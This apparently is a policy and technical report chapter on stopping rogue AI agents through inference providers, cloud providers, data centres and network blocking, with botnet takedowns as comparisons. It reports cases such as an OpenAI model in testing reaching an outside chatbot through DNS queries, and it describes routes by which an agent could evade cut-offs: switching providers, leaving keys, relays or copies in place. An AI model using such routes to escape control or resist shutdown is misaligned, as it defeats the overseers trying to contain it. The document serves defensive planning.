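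Like Control Room, the gateway checks who is asking before any request reaches a model. Unlike a ban by one provider, a block at the gateway covers every provider the company buys models from. However, the company has to impose the block itself, so the gateway doesn't help the pump supplier if everyone at the manufacturer is asleep. The block also fails if the agent can get round the gateway, for example with a provider key that an employee left in a file. The company can prevent this by letting its agents' machines connect to model providers only through the gateway.

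Sometimes it is right to cut off every agent that uses a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company gave to a limited internal group for long-running tasks, which revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, then built new tests, improved the model's behaviour and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Stopping individual agents would have made less sense, because the fault lay in the model and any agent using it might have repeated the failure.

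After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI went further and paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. OpenAI says that raising security in its research environments has caused great expense and delay. A broad pause is reasonable when nobody yet knows which runs are dangerous, but the expense and delay give a laboratory a reason to hesitate before ordering another. A system that can stop a single job lets the laboratory act on a suspicion with less disruption.

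### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The broadest cut-off of this kind came in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in response to a US export-control directive against foreign users. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so American customers lost access too.

The episode shows how much power a provider has over hosted models. Anthropic could end access for all its customers on its own, without entering their machines or asking an outside service to revoke a credential. If the purchasing agent had used one of these models, it would have received no further instructions from the model, even if the manufacturer had lost control of the harness.

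Anthropic lacked information about its users, and a provider would have a similar problem if the pump supplier asked it to stop "the agent that keeps ordering pumps". The provider would first have to match those orders to an account, and the supplier's records might contain nothing that helped. A shared agent ID could link the orders to the account.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies that build the most powerful AI systems to keep a working means of slowing, pausing or turning them off, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies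 would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the department would have to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. The bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

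For containing a rogue agent, the duty to have a working switch matters more than the government's power to order its use. A company can take up to 15 days to report an incident, and the agent can keep acting during that time unless the company uses the switch itself. The duty also applies to whole systems, so a company could comply with a switch that turns a model off for everyone, which would be a drastic measure if only one purchasing agent needed to be stopped.

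The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, one of the cases that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to third parties, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The revenue threshold could also exclude newly launched models, however capable, if it applies to each model separately, because they would have no previous year of revenue to count.

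Lawmakers also disagree about who should control the switch. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, told reporters, according to FOX 13 Seattle. He wants the companies that own the models to control it. Under Lieu and Moran's bill the companies would operate the switch, so Kennedy's objection applies to the department's power to order a shutdown. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case partly supports his objection, since a government order aimed at some users ended access for all of them. But a company that loses revenue every hour of a shutdown may wait too long to start one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill in September, but that senators expected no early movement on it or on two other AI bills.

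On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If Congress doesn't, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. They might then have an easier time in the House, where Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring see support in both parties for mandatory kill switches, but say the scope and timing of any AI law are uncertain because a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress.

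### If the agent changes models

A ban by one provider doesn't apply at others. Many harnesses can use models from several companies, and operators often set up a second provider in case the first has an outage. Such a harness may treat a ban as an outage and automatically send its next request to the second provider. The harness still has the task and a record of what has happened, so the new model has what it needs to continue.

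If an agent cut off by one provider switches to another provider's model, whether it keeps doing harm depends on what went wrong. If the fault was specific to the first model, the second may read the agent's record, see dozens of identical orders and stop. If a malicious email hijacked the agent, the email may still be in the record, and the second model may follow its instructions too. An attacker who controls the harness can supply a key for another provider themselves.

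Cutting off inference makes it harder for an agent to resist being stopped, because the agent must prepare in advance. Once it loses access to its model, it can't plan how to replace it. It would need to have already left behind a working program that contacts another model, together with a key, a new API account or an open-weight copy that no provider controls. The September incident at OpenAI suggests that such preparation is possible even in a restricted environment, because a model there used DNS queries to reach an outside chatbot that OpenAI could not switch off. Contacting a chatbot falls far short of handing over an agent's work to it, but code left running after a stop could in principle use the same route.

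Providers could warn one another about agents they have banned. But the second provider would see a different account and key, so the warning would help only if it included something that identified the agent at both companies. Supporters of this approach can reply that few companies host the most capable models, and that agreements among them would cover the agents able to do the most damage. That is a good argument when an agent needs one of those models, as it might to break into a well-defended network. An agent that orders pumps could probably use a less capable, cheaper model from a smaller provider.

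None of this touches the rented-cloud agent or the self-hosted agent, which have no API account to close.

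## The case for halting agents at cloud providers and data centres

The software firm's code-maintenance agent has no account with an inference provider. Its model and harness both run on machines that the firm rents from a cloud provider. If the cloud provider stops those machines, the agent can't choose or carry out another action. Any scripts it started there also stop, whereas they could have kept running if the agent had only lost access to its model. Stopping the machines works even if the code-hosting site or any other service fails to check a credential.

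The agent has little chance of resisting a shutdown by the provider. A rented machine is usually a *virtual machine*, one of several simulated computers that share a physical server. A program called the *hypervisor* runs beneath them and gives each one its memory and processor time. Even an agent with full administrator rights on its virtual machine can't prevent the hypervisor from stopping that machine, unless the agent finds a flaw in the hypervisor. The provider can shut the machine down without reading the agent's data or knowing which model it uses.

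### From one machine to a whole region

A cloud provider can act against one machine, a customer's whole account, or a cluster or region. Wider measures are more likely to catch every copy of the agent, but they also stop more unrelated work.

| Measure | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one virtual machine | Its traffic with other machines | Running programs, memory and disk |
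| Suspend it | All its programs | Saved copies of memory and disk |
| Stop it | All its programs | The disk, but not the contents of memory |
| Delete it | All its programs | Backups, and any disks stored separately |
| Suspend the customer's account | The customer's use of the provider's services | Anything the agent runs under other accounts or at other providers |
| Shut a cluster or region | Every machine there, whoever rents it | Copies in other places |

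Isolation works poorly against the rented-cloud agent because the agent's model is on the isolated machine, so it can still plan and delete files and logs. Isolation may also be incomplete at first. Amazon's documentation has long warned that changing a machine's virtual firewall may leave existing connections open, so an upload in progress could continue. A different kind of filter interrupts such connections immediately, but it applies to every machine on the same section of the customer's network.

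Suspending the account reaches machines that nobody has connected with the agent yet. Amazon's customer agreement allows it to suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use of its services poses a security risk to those services or to anyone else. Suspension could take the software firm's website offline along with the agent. The firm could reduce that risk by following advice from Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert, reported in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, to divide its agents into small groups that it can manage with the cloud platform's existing controls. If the firm also kept its agents in a separate account from its website, the provider could suspend the agents' account and leave the website online.

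Shutting down a cloud region, which is a group of data centres in one area, to stop a single agent would be far out of proportion to the threat. When a fault hit Amazon's Virginia region in October 2025, banks and messaging apps in other countries lost service. A shutdown on that scale might make sense if agents had spread so far through a provider's systems that nobody could tell which machines were clean. Shutting down a cluster that one laboratory uses for its own research is easier to justify, because only that laboratory's work stops.

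### Machines that start again

An agent may start running again after its machine is stopped, without any effort of its own. Many customers have their cloud provider replace failed machines automatically. Amazon's service treats a stopped machine as failed, so it deletes the machine and starts a new one from a saved image. If the image includes the harness, the agent may be running again within minutes. Deleting the old machine may also destroy the evidence on its disk.

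Restoring a backup carries a similar risk. A copy of the disk may contain the agent's harness, its scheduled tasks and any keys stored in its files, so the firm could restart the agent while trying to repair the damage it did.

Stopping a machine in Frankfurt also does nothing to one in Virginia, even if both belong to the same account. The code-maintenance agent may have used its cloud token to rent machines in a region that the firm never uses. It may also have created *serverless functions*, small programs that the provider runs on a schedule or in response to an event. These don't depend on any machine the customer has rented.

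It therefore makes sense to revoke the agent's cloud token first, so that the agent can't add anything else. The firm or the provider can then list what the account is running in every region, turn off automatic replacement and stop the machines. The list may still be hard to interpret. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are no established methods for telling when an agent has created a sub-agent, which may need stopping too.

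Some agents are spread over several machines by design. NVIDIA, which has worked with Anthropic on securing Claude Managed Agents, says the product runs an agent's loop on one server and does its work elsewhere, in *sandboxes* (closed-off workspaces). This separation makes it harder for a misbehaving agent to interfere with its own harness. But stopping a sandbox doesn't stop the loop, which may be able to continue its work in another sandbox.

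### Evidence lost from memory

Stopping a machine wipes its memory, which may hold the only copy of a script the agent was running or the addresses of other machines it was contacting. Investigators can use this information to find other copies of the agent and decide which credentials to revoke, so stopping the machine too soon can make the rest of the containment harder.

Suspending a machine saves the contents of its memory before halting it. But Google's documentation has long excluded machines with graphics chips from suspension, and an agent running its own model is likely to need one of those. Amazon's equivalent works only if the customer enabled it when creating the machine.

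Otherwise, investigators can isolate the machine, copy its memory and then stop it. The agent keeps running while they make the copy, which is an acceptable risk if it has been submitting bad code for review, but not if it is deleting the firm's files. Then it is better to stop the machine immediately and lose the contents of its memory. The firm can reduce this loss by sending the harness's logs, as it produces them, to an account that the agent can't alter.

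### Finding the machine

Before a provider can stop a machine, somebody has to find it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, put this first in their list of emergency measures. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. Their example of a clue is the agent's IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. If the code-hosting site wanted to trace the software firm's agent, it could proceed as follows:

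1. It takes the IP address and the exact time of the harmful requests from its logs.
2. It looks up the address in a public register, which names the cloud provider that holds it.
3. It sends the address, the time and the relevant logs to the provider's abuse desk.
4. The provider checks which customer was using the address at that moment. The time matters because cloud addresses pass from one customer to another.

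Amazon accepts such reports by email or through a web form. According to its guidance for customers, it forwards the complaint to the account holder and may block the machines or suspend the account if it gets no answer within 24 hours. This is a sensible way to treat an innocent firm whose server has been hacked, but a rogue agent can do a lot in a day, and one that can read the firm's email will also see the complaint. Amazon's contract allows it to act sooner, so in an urgent case how soon it acts depends largely on how quickly its staff believe the report.

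In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to give anyone an electronic way to report illegal content. But this procedure is poorly suited to an intrusion in progress, because it is mainly meant for material such as illegal posts and listings.

The address may also lead to the wrong machine. If the agent sends its traffic through a relay, the report goes to the relay's provider, whose records may not show where the traffic came from. In Barnett and colleagues' optimistic scenario, a rogue AI has reached only a few data centres, which are easy to locate. In their pessimistic scenario, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers), and finding them all could be "effectively impossible".

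### Telling an agent from other software

Finding rogue agents before anyone complains is harder for a provider, because it usually promises not to read its customers' data, and some machines encrypt their memory so that the provider can't. It can still see what kind of machine a customer has rented, how hard the chips are working, how much data goes in and out, and when the customer rents more machines.

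These signs may show that someone is running a large model, but not that the model is part of an agent. The software firm could use the same model on the same machine for a customer-service chatbot. An agent differs from a chatbot mainly in what the harness does with the model's output. A machine that suddenly tries to connect to thousands of unfamiliar addresses is more suspicious, though a human attacker's machine would do the same.

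Chan and colleagues propose starting with large deployments, which are easier to notice because they use so much computing power. Such a deployment could contain a vast number of agents and greatly increase one user's impact. Once a provider had established that a large deployment was running agents, it could ask the customer for proof of safeguards such as agent IDs, real-time monitoring or activity logs. The proposal could reach many agents built on open-weight models, since businesses usually rent computing power from cloud providers, which can supply it more cheaply at scale.

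The proposal offers no method for establishing that the deployment consists of agents, which is the difficult part. It would also miss the software firm's agent, which is too small to stand out. Chan and colleagues themselves point out that a handful of companies dominate the cloud market, so watching all of their customers would come close to watching much of society, and a provider with poor security could expose what it learned. They call for more research before anyone adopts such measures.

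A provider can stop an agent without recognising it as one. An attack from a rented machine breaks the provider's rules whether a person, an ordinary script or an agent is behind it, and the provider can find the machine from a report with the right address and time. Recognising agents matters mainly when they haven't yet done anything outsiders can see.

### What providers must know about their customers

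Barnett and colleagues also suggest strict identity checks on cloud customers to make it harder for a rogue AI to acquire more machines. Providers that ran these "know your customer" checks, as banks already do, would also know whom to call when an agent misbehaves.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. According to the law firm Blank Rome, US providers and their foreign resellers would have to run a written customer identification programme, the department could restrict access for certain foreign customers, and providers would have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

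A rule proposed by the Department of Commerce would require cloud providers to keep records that would be useful for tracing an agent's operator. According to CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, these would include each foreign customer's name, payment details and telephone number, and the IP address and time of every visit to the account. CDT, a civil liberties group, supported the rule's aim but objected to how much data providers would keep and for how long. It also argued that existing privacy law forbids some of the disclosures unless the government first obtains a subpoena or similar order. The proposal had not become law when AGORA, a database of AI legislation, summarised a March 2025 copy in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

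A narrower US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced US chips in other countries. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An NVIDIA H100 chip scores roughly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, a figure also given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

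This is a considerable change for the cloud business, because the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that suppliers must now ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from restricted countries, and that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Data centres may also need to learn who their customers' customers are and how they use the capacity, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

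Those records might help investigators trace a large group of agents through a chain of resellers, but they would rarely help with a single agent, which could run on one server with eight chips or fewer. The rule also focuses on who owns a customer, but an American or European firm's agent can go rogue as easily as a Chinese firm's.

The NIS2 Directive, the European Union's main cybersecurity law for cloud providers, requires them to manage their own security risks and report serious incidents. It requires only companies that register internet domain names to verify customers' details.

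Even strict identity checks wouldn't have kept the code-maintenance agent off the cloud, because it runs under the firm's own account and the firm would pass them. The checks are more useful against an agent or attacker trying to rent machines under a new name.

### Emergency shutdown

The measures so far assume a limited number of machines and a provider willing to act. Barnett and colleagues consider what governments would need in a larger emergency, such as a rogue AI running across a data centre or an attacker using AI for a large-scale cyberattack. They call shutting down an AI system confined to data centres "relatively technically straightforward", but are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that has spread widely across personal computers.

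Their readiness ratings show the same contrast. They rate data-centre controls high, meaning that no technological hurdles remain. These controls include switches that disable chips, limits on the connections between chips, and attempts to classify workloads from outside measurements. They rate controls on consumer computers low, meaning that not even working prototypes exist.

The ratings are preliminary judgements. The high one covers cutting power to a rack of chips, which is simple, and the much harder task of working out what the rack is doing from its power use. A high rating doesn't mean that anyone has made the necessary arrangements. To shut down a data centre quickly, a government would need the legal authority, a contact on duty at the site and a plan for any hospital or bank that relied on the same machines.

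For an AI that has spread beyond data centres, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and using pervasive cyber weapons. These measures would themselves cause enormous harm, so they could be justified only against a catastrophe. Because there is no milder option, there is good reason to stop a dangerous agent while it is still in a data centre, and to prepare the means of doing so in advance.

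Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, is more sceptical. He told IT Brew that a universal switch was "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He would rather have companies control their own agents and defend their systems against everyone else's. That is sound advice for a company, but it would give a government few ways to stop a dangerous agent that was already out of control.

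### Hardware that watches the agent

NVIDIA announced a design in September 2026 that moves part of the control into the server. The first of its two main components, OpenShell, is software that runs each agent in a sandbox. A supervisor program outside the sandbox checks every outgoing request against the operator's rules. The supervisor also keeps the real credentials and adds them to a request only after it passes the checks, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*. An agent confined this way has no real keys to copy elsewhere, which reduces the risk that its credentials will remain usable after the machine is halted.

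The second component, Sentry, runs on a *data processing unit* (DPU), a separate processor that handles a server's network and storage traffic. Sentry inspects agents' requests and the responses they receive, verifies each agent's identity and enforces limits on the data and services it can use. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") explains that Sentry should keep working even if an agent escapes its sandbox or somebody takes over the host, because it is independent of the server's operating system.

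NVIDIA claims that Sentry quarantines and stops an agent within milliseconds when it tries to cross its software boundary. That is plausible for a request that breaks a clear rule, since the DPU can block it, but the claim comes from the company selling the hardware and covers only violations that Sentry detects. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* notes that each organisation has to write its own rules, and that the system won't prevent an agent from making mistakes. If the manufacturer's rules allow its purchasing agent to order from the pump supplier, the fiftieth identical order might look as legitimate as the first. Sentry can use specialised AI models to look for unusual behaviour, but Hardwareluxx says it is unclear whether Sentry will reliably recognise problems.

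OpenShell is already widely available and can run on other companies' hardware. Sentry is part of a reference design that server makers and cloud companies can build on, and it needs NVIDIA's BlueField-4 DPU. NVIDIA builds that processor into every computing and storage system in its Vera Rubin line, but many older servers will lack it, and an operator who doesn't want a watchdog can choose other hardware.

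More ambitious hardware controls are still proposals. Chips could report their own location, or refuse to run work that breaks a usage policy, which would help an outside authority find and stop an agent whose operator refused to cooperate. Barnett and colleagues rated both ideas low on readiness in 2025. Sentry doesn't help against an uncooperative operator, because it enforces the rules of whoever runs the server.

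## The case for blocking agents at the network

An operator who doesn't want to be monitored can run an open-weight model on their own server, where no inference provider can close the agent's account and no cloud provider can stop its machine. But every agent needs an internet connection to act on outside systems, for example to send an email or make a payment, whichever model it runs and whoever owns its hardware. The company that provides the connection can cut it.

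Blocking traffic also works when there is no credential to revoke. If an agent breaks into a service through a software flaw, its requests still come from some address, and a firewall can drop them. The people running the firewall can start blocking before they know who or what is attacking them, which could save time in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which players had to recommend a US response to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI.

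| Measure | Who can do it | How soon it works | What else it cuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close outbound traffic at the gateway | The operator | Seconds | Other programs on the same machine |
| Block the agent's address at the target | The target or its content-delivery network | Seconds to minutes | Anyone who shares the address |
| Take over a domain name | The company that registered it, usually under a court order | Minutes to a day or so | Every site and mailbox under the name |
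| Disconnect the server | Its internet provider | Minutes | Everything on the same connection |
| Withdraw routes | The network that announces the addresses | Minutes | Usually at least 256 addresses |
| Shut down a country's internet | A government that controls its internet providers | Minutes to hours | Most online services in the country |
| Shut down the global internet | Nobody alone | Unknown | Banking, public safety and much else |

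These times start when the organisation in the second column acts. Persuading it to act, or getting a court order, can take days or weeks.

### Closing the operator's gateway

A company's network usually connects to the internet through a *gateway*, which can pass or drop traffic. *Egress control* means limiting what traffic may leave the network. The purchasing agent has no reason to contact most of the internet, so the manufacturer can give the gateway an allowlist of four destinations: the inference provider, the supplier, the email service and the accounting service. If the agent goes rogue, an administrator deletes the four entries and resets any open connections. This cuts off the agent's access to its tools and its model at the same time.

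An allowlist also limits the damage an agent can do before anyone notices a problem. The agent can't switch to a second inference provider or open an account with a new email service, because neither is on the list.

Network blocking does not prevent harm done through permitted destinations, such as the repeated pump orders. The code-maintenance agent needs its code-hosting site and could publish the firm's secrets there. Encryption usually hides the content of this traffic, leaving only its destination visible to the gateway. Companies can also easily overlook some channels. The OpenAI model that reached an outside chatbot in September used DNS queries, which many gateways let through because almost all software needs them. A company can close that route by making its agents use a DNS server that answers only for names on the allowlist.

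### Blocking the agent's address at the target

A service that an agent is attacking can block the agent's IP address without anyone's permission. Large sites often do this through a *content-delivery network*, a company such as Cloudflare that receives visitors' requests on a site's behalf and passes on the acceptable ones.

However, an IP address is a poor way to single out an agent. Mobile operators routinely put many customers behind one address, and an agent can send its traffic through a relay in somebody else's home. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how Kimwolf, a botnet that appeared in late 2025, turned millions of TV boxes, digital picture frames and routers into relays for malicious traffic. A site that blocks those addresses also blocks the households that own the devices.

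The latest version of the Kimwolf botnet makes its traffic look like the Chrome browser's, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. A site under attack can't tell the bots from its customers, so it has to serve every request or turn some customers away. An agent that works through an ordinary browser would pose the same problem without any disguise.

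Internet providers can also block traffic to an address, which may do even more unintended damage than blocking traffic from it. Since early 2025, Spanish providers have repeatedly blocked Cloudflare addresses during football matches to stop pirated broadcasts. This has also cut off unrelated websites that share those addresses.

### Taking over a domain name

Domain seizures work against an agent, or an attacker controlling one, that runs its own server under a domain name. Suppose such an agent registers a domain from which its copies collect instructions. A court can order the domain's registrar to hand it over. The new holder then points the domain at a *sinkhole*, a server that answers the copies without giving them instructions and records their addresses, which helps investigators find them. Some copies may still reach the old server for a while, because DNS servers store earlier answers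 for a few minutes to a day or more.

Seizing a domain does not stop an agent that only visits other people's sites. Seizing the domain of the self-hosted agent's email service would stop the agent's messages, but also those of every other customer of the service.

Attackers have also found ways to avoid using ordinary domains. CyberScoop reports that the new Kimwolf looks up its command server in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory on a blockchain that thousands of computers copy, so no company can hand over the entry. If the lookup fails, Kimwolf tries an address on Tor, a network that hides where a server is. An agent could use the same services.

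### Disconnecting a server or withdrawing its routes

The self-hosted agent's internet provider can match the agent's IP address to a customer and disconnect that customer's line. The agent then can't reach any outside service over that line, whatever credentials or relays it has. Disconnecting the line also takes the rest of the office offline.

If the provider refuses, larger networks that carry the traffic can *null-route* the server's address, which means dropping all packets to or from it. Lumen, a global network operator, blocked more than 550 addresses linked to Kimwolf and a related botnet within a few months, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*. Traffic that doesn't cross a network applying the null route still gets through.

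Withdrawing a route has a wider reach. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks which blocks of addresses they can deliver to. When a network stops announcing a block, its neighbours pass the withdrawal on, and within minutes most of the internet has no path to those addresses. The agent can still send packets out but gets no replies, so it can't log in to anything, though it could still help to crudely flood a target with traffic.

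Most networks ignore route announcements for blocks smaller than 256 addresses, so withdrawing the route to one server usually disconnects the other servers in its block too. Withdrawal is therefore better suited to disconnecting a laboratory's whole research cluster or a hosting company that shelters attackers.

Blocking the network can lock out the people trying to fix the problem. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another, and its DNS servers automatically withdrew their routes. Facebook's services were down for about six hours, partly because engineers lost their usual remote access and had to go to the data centres in person.

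### Shutting down a country's internet, or everyone's

In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered the country's internet providers offline. Most of them withdrew their routes within about half an hour, and service stayed down for around five days. A government can evidently cut off internet access quickly if a few providers carry nearly all of the country's traffic. Such a shutdown would not affect copies of an agent in other countries, or stop a copy inside the country from attacking machines on its own local network.

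*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, assesses three last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. One is a global internet shutdown, which would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. The others are nuclear explosions in space that would damage electronics on the ground, and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026).

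Vermeer considers three ways of doing this, which governments could combine:

- **Routing.** The largest backbone companies could all withdraw their routes at once, which would make nearly the entire internet unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, so Washington couldn't simply order them to do it. Monitoring systems would notice the withdrawals and might automatically reverse them.
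- **Domain names.** DNS depends on 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this may be the more tractable option. Because other servers store earlier answers, most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also skip DNS and use numerical addresses.
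- **Physical connections.** Networks exchange traffic at more than a thousand *internet exchange points*, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables link countries and continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private links and connections within countries would remain.

Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in any useful time, because it has so many alternative paths. He considers the routing and DNS options feasible, at least temporarily, but only if the AI can't find a way around them, which he doubts would hold for a highly capable AI. Any of these shutdowns would also severely disrupt essential services. At best, they would contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from infected machines without the internet to coordinate the work.

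He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should plan together in advance and put prevention first. Many of the players in Smith and colleagues' exercise thought an effective response to such an attack might be nearly impossible.

Vermeer's paper is a preliminary analysis of an extreme case and deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing up networks. It suggests that less destructive options would probably be better where authorities can identify specific targets, so his doubts about a global shutdown don't count against disconnecting one server. No one could justify a DNS shutdown to stop an ordinary erring agent, although it would work best against that kind of agent, because its harness contacts services by name.

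### What happened after botnet takedowns

Nobody has published before-and-after figures for rogue agents blocked at the network. Botnets are the closest measured comparison, because police and companies have spent years cutting hijacked computers off from the people who control them.

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of six major botnets, according to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009). In November 2008 its two internet providers disconnected it after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. Attempts to deliver spam fell by about 60 per cent, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*. Other estimates ranged from 5 to 90 per cent, and Spamhaus suspects that the low ones counted only spam that had already passed a filter. Clayton confirmed the drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000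 customers.

Disconnecting McColo reduced spam immediately, but it came after several years of warnings from Spamhaus and others, and the effect didn't last. Days later, McColo bought a new connection through a reseller, and its bots sent spam again for a few hours until the carrier cut it off. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that spam began rising after two weeks and regained its old level in about four months.

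Emotet, a botnet that spread other criminals' malware, stayed offline longer. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its infrastructure, including at least 700 servers (Paganini, *Operation Reacharound*, 2021). Police also uninstalled the malware from infected computers. Emotet's operators brought new command servers online that November (The Record, *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, 2021). The uninstallation probably helps explain the ten-month gap, because the operators had to infect computers again instead of reconnecting to them.

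The Lumma takedown of May 2025 had much less effect. Lumma is a password-stealing program that criminals rent, and the authorities and their private partners seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that Lumma targeted only slightly fewer of the company's customer accounts that month. By July the number was back to its usual level. Lumma's operators had moved many of their domains from Cloudflare to hosts in Russia, which may respond more slowly to police requests. Trend Micro sees only its own customers, so the effect elsewhere may have been different.

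In March 2026 authorities seized domains and servers belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Kimwolf's replacement, the version that uses the Ethereum directory, had been active since February, although CyberScoop says it is unclear whether the same people made it.

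These prominent cases aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that a network block gives defenders between a few weeks and most of a year against a determined opponent. That is plenty of time to find and wipe one server, but perhaps not enough to clean up millions of machines.

### Agents without a command server

Ordinary bots do little without orders. After McColo went offline, the security company FireEye observed more than 450,000 of them trying and failing to reach their command servers, according to eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*. The purchasing agent could likewise do little if it lost its connection to the inference provider. The self-hosted agent runs its model on the same machine, so it has no command server to cut off.

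Sality, a botnet that ran for more than 20 years, is a closer comparison for a group of such agents. It began as a conventional botnet but evolved to work without a central server, with infected machines passing orders to one another. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the company and law enforcement disrupted it on 31 August. Each machine kept a list of others and checked every 40 minutes whether they were online. Because the machines never verified who was contacting them, CrowdStrike could join the network, remove the genuine entries from these lists and insert its own sinkholes. CrowdStrike says the operation isolated the infected machines, which numbered more than 15,000.

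That account comes from a company that took part, and it is too early to know how well the isolation will last. The method also relied on weaknesses that Sality's operator could not practically fix, but agents that write code could change how they communicate once they noticed that their messages weren't arriving.

Other differences make agents easier to contain than botnets. Kimwolf runs on cheap TV boxes, but a capable open-weight model needs expensive chips, so fewer machines can run it. Botnet owners also earn money by rebuilding their networks, while the operator of an agent that has gone wrong by accident usually wants it stopped. The recovery times above are therefore a better guide to cases involving attackers, or agents that resist being stopped, than to accidents.

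### If the agent changes address

If the payment service blocks the self-hosted agent's address, the agent can rent a relay and return from a new address within minutes. The operators of the Kimwolf botnet did something similar on a larger scale, quickly setting up and abandoning servers. Krebs on Security reports that they later moved some of their control traffic to I2P, an anonymity network, and disrupted the network for its other users.

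The objection that an agent can switch to a new relay is strong against blocks near the target, which have to anticipate every address the agent might use, but much weaker against blocks near the agent. If the internet provider disconnects the agent's server, a new relay doesn't help, because the agent can't reach it. The agent would need a second connection, such as a mobile modem, or a copy already running somewhere else. But somebody has to find the server first, whereas a target such as a payment service can block an address as soon as it appears in the logs. A block at the target can still provide a few minutes to fix a software flaw or revoke a credential.

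When an agent has several connections, it makes sense to cut them all at once so that it can't use one to replace another. In May 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners simultaneously cut all four command channels of Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, according to *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026).

### When a blocked agent keeps running

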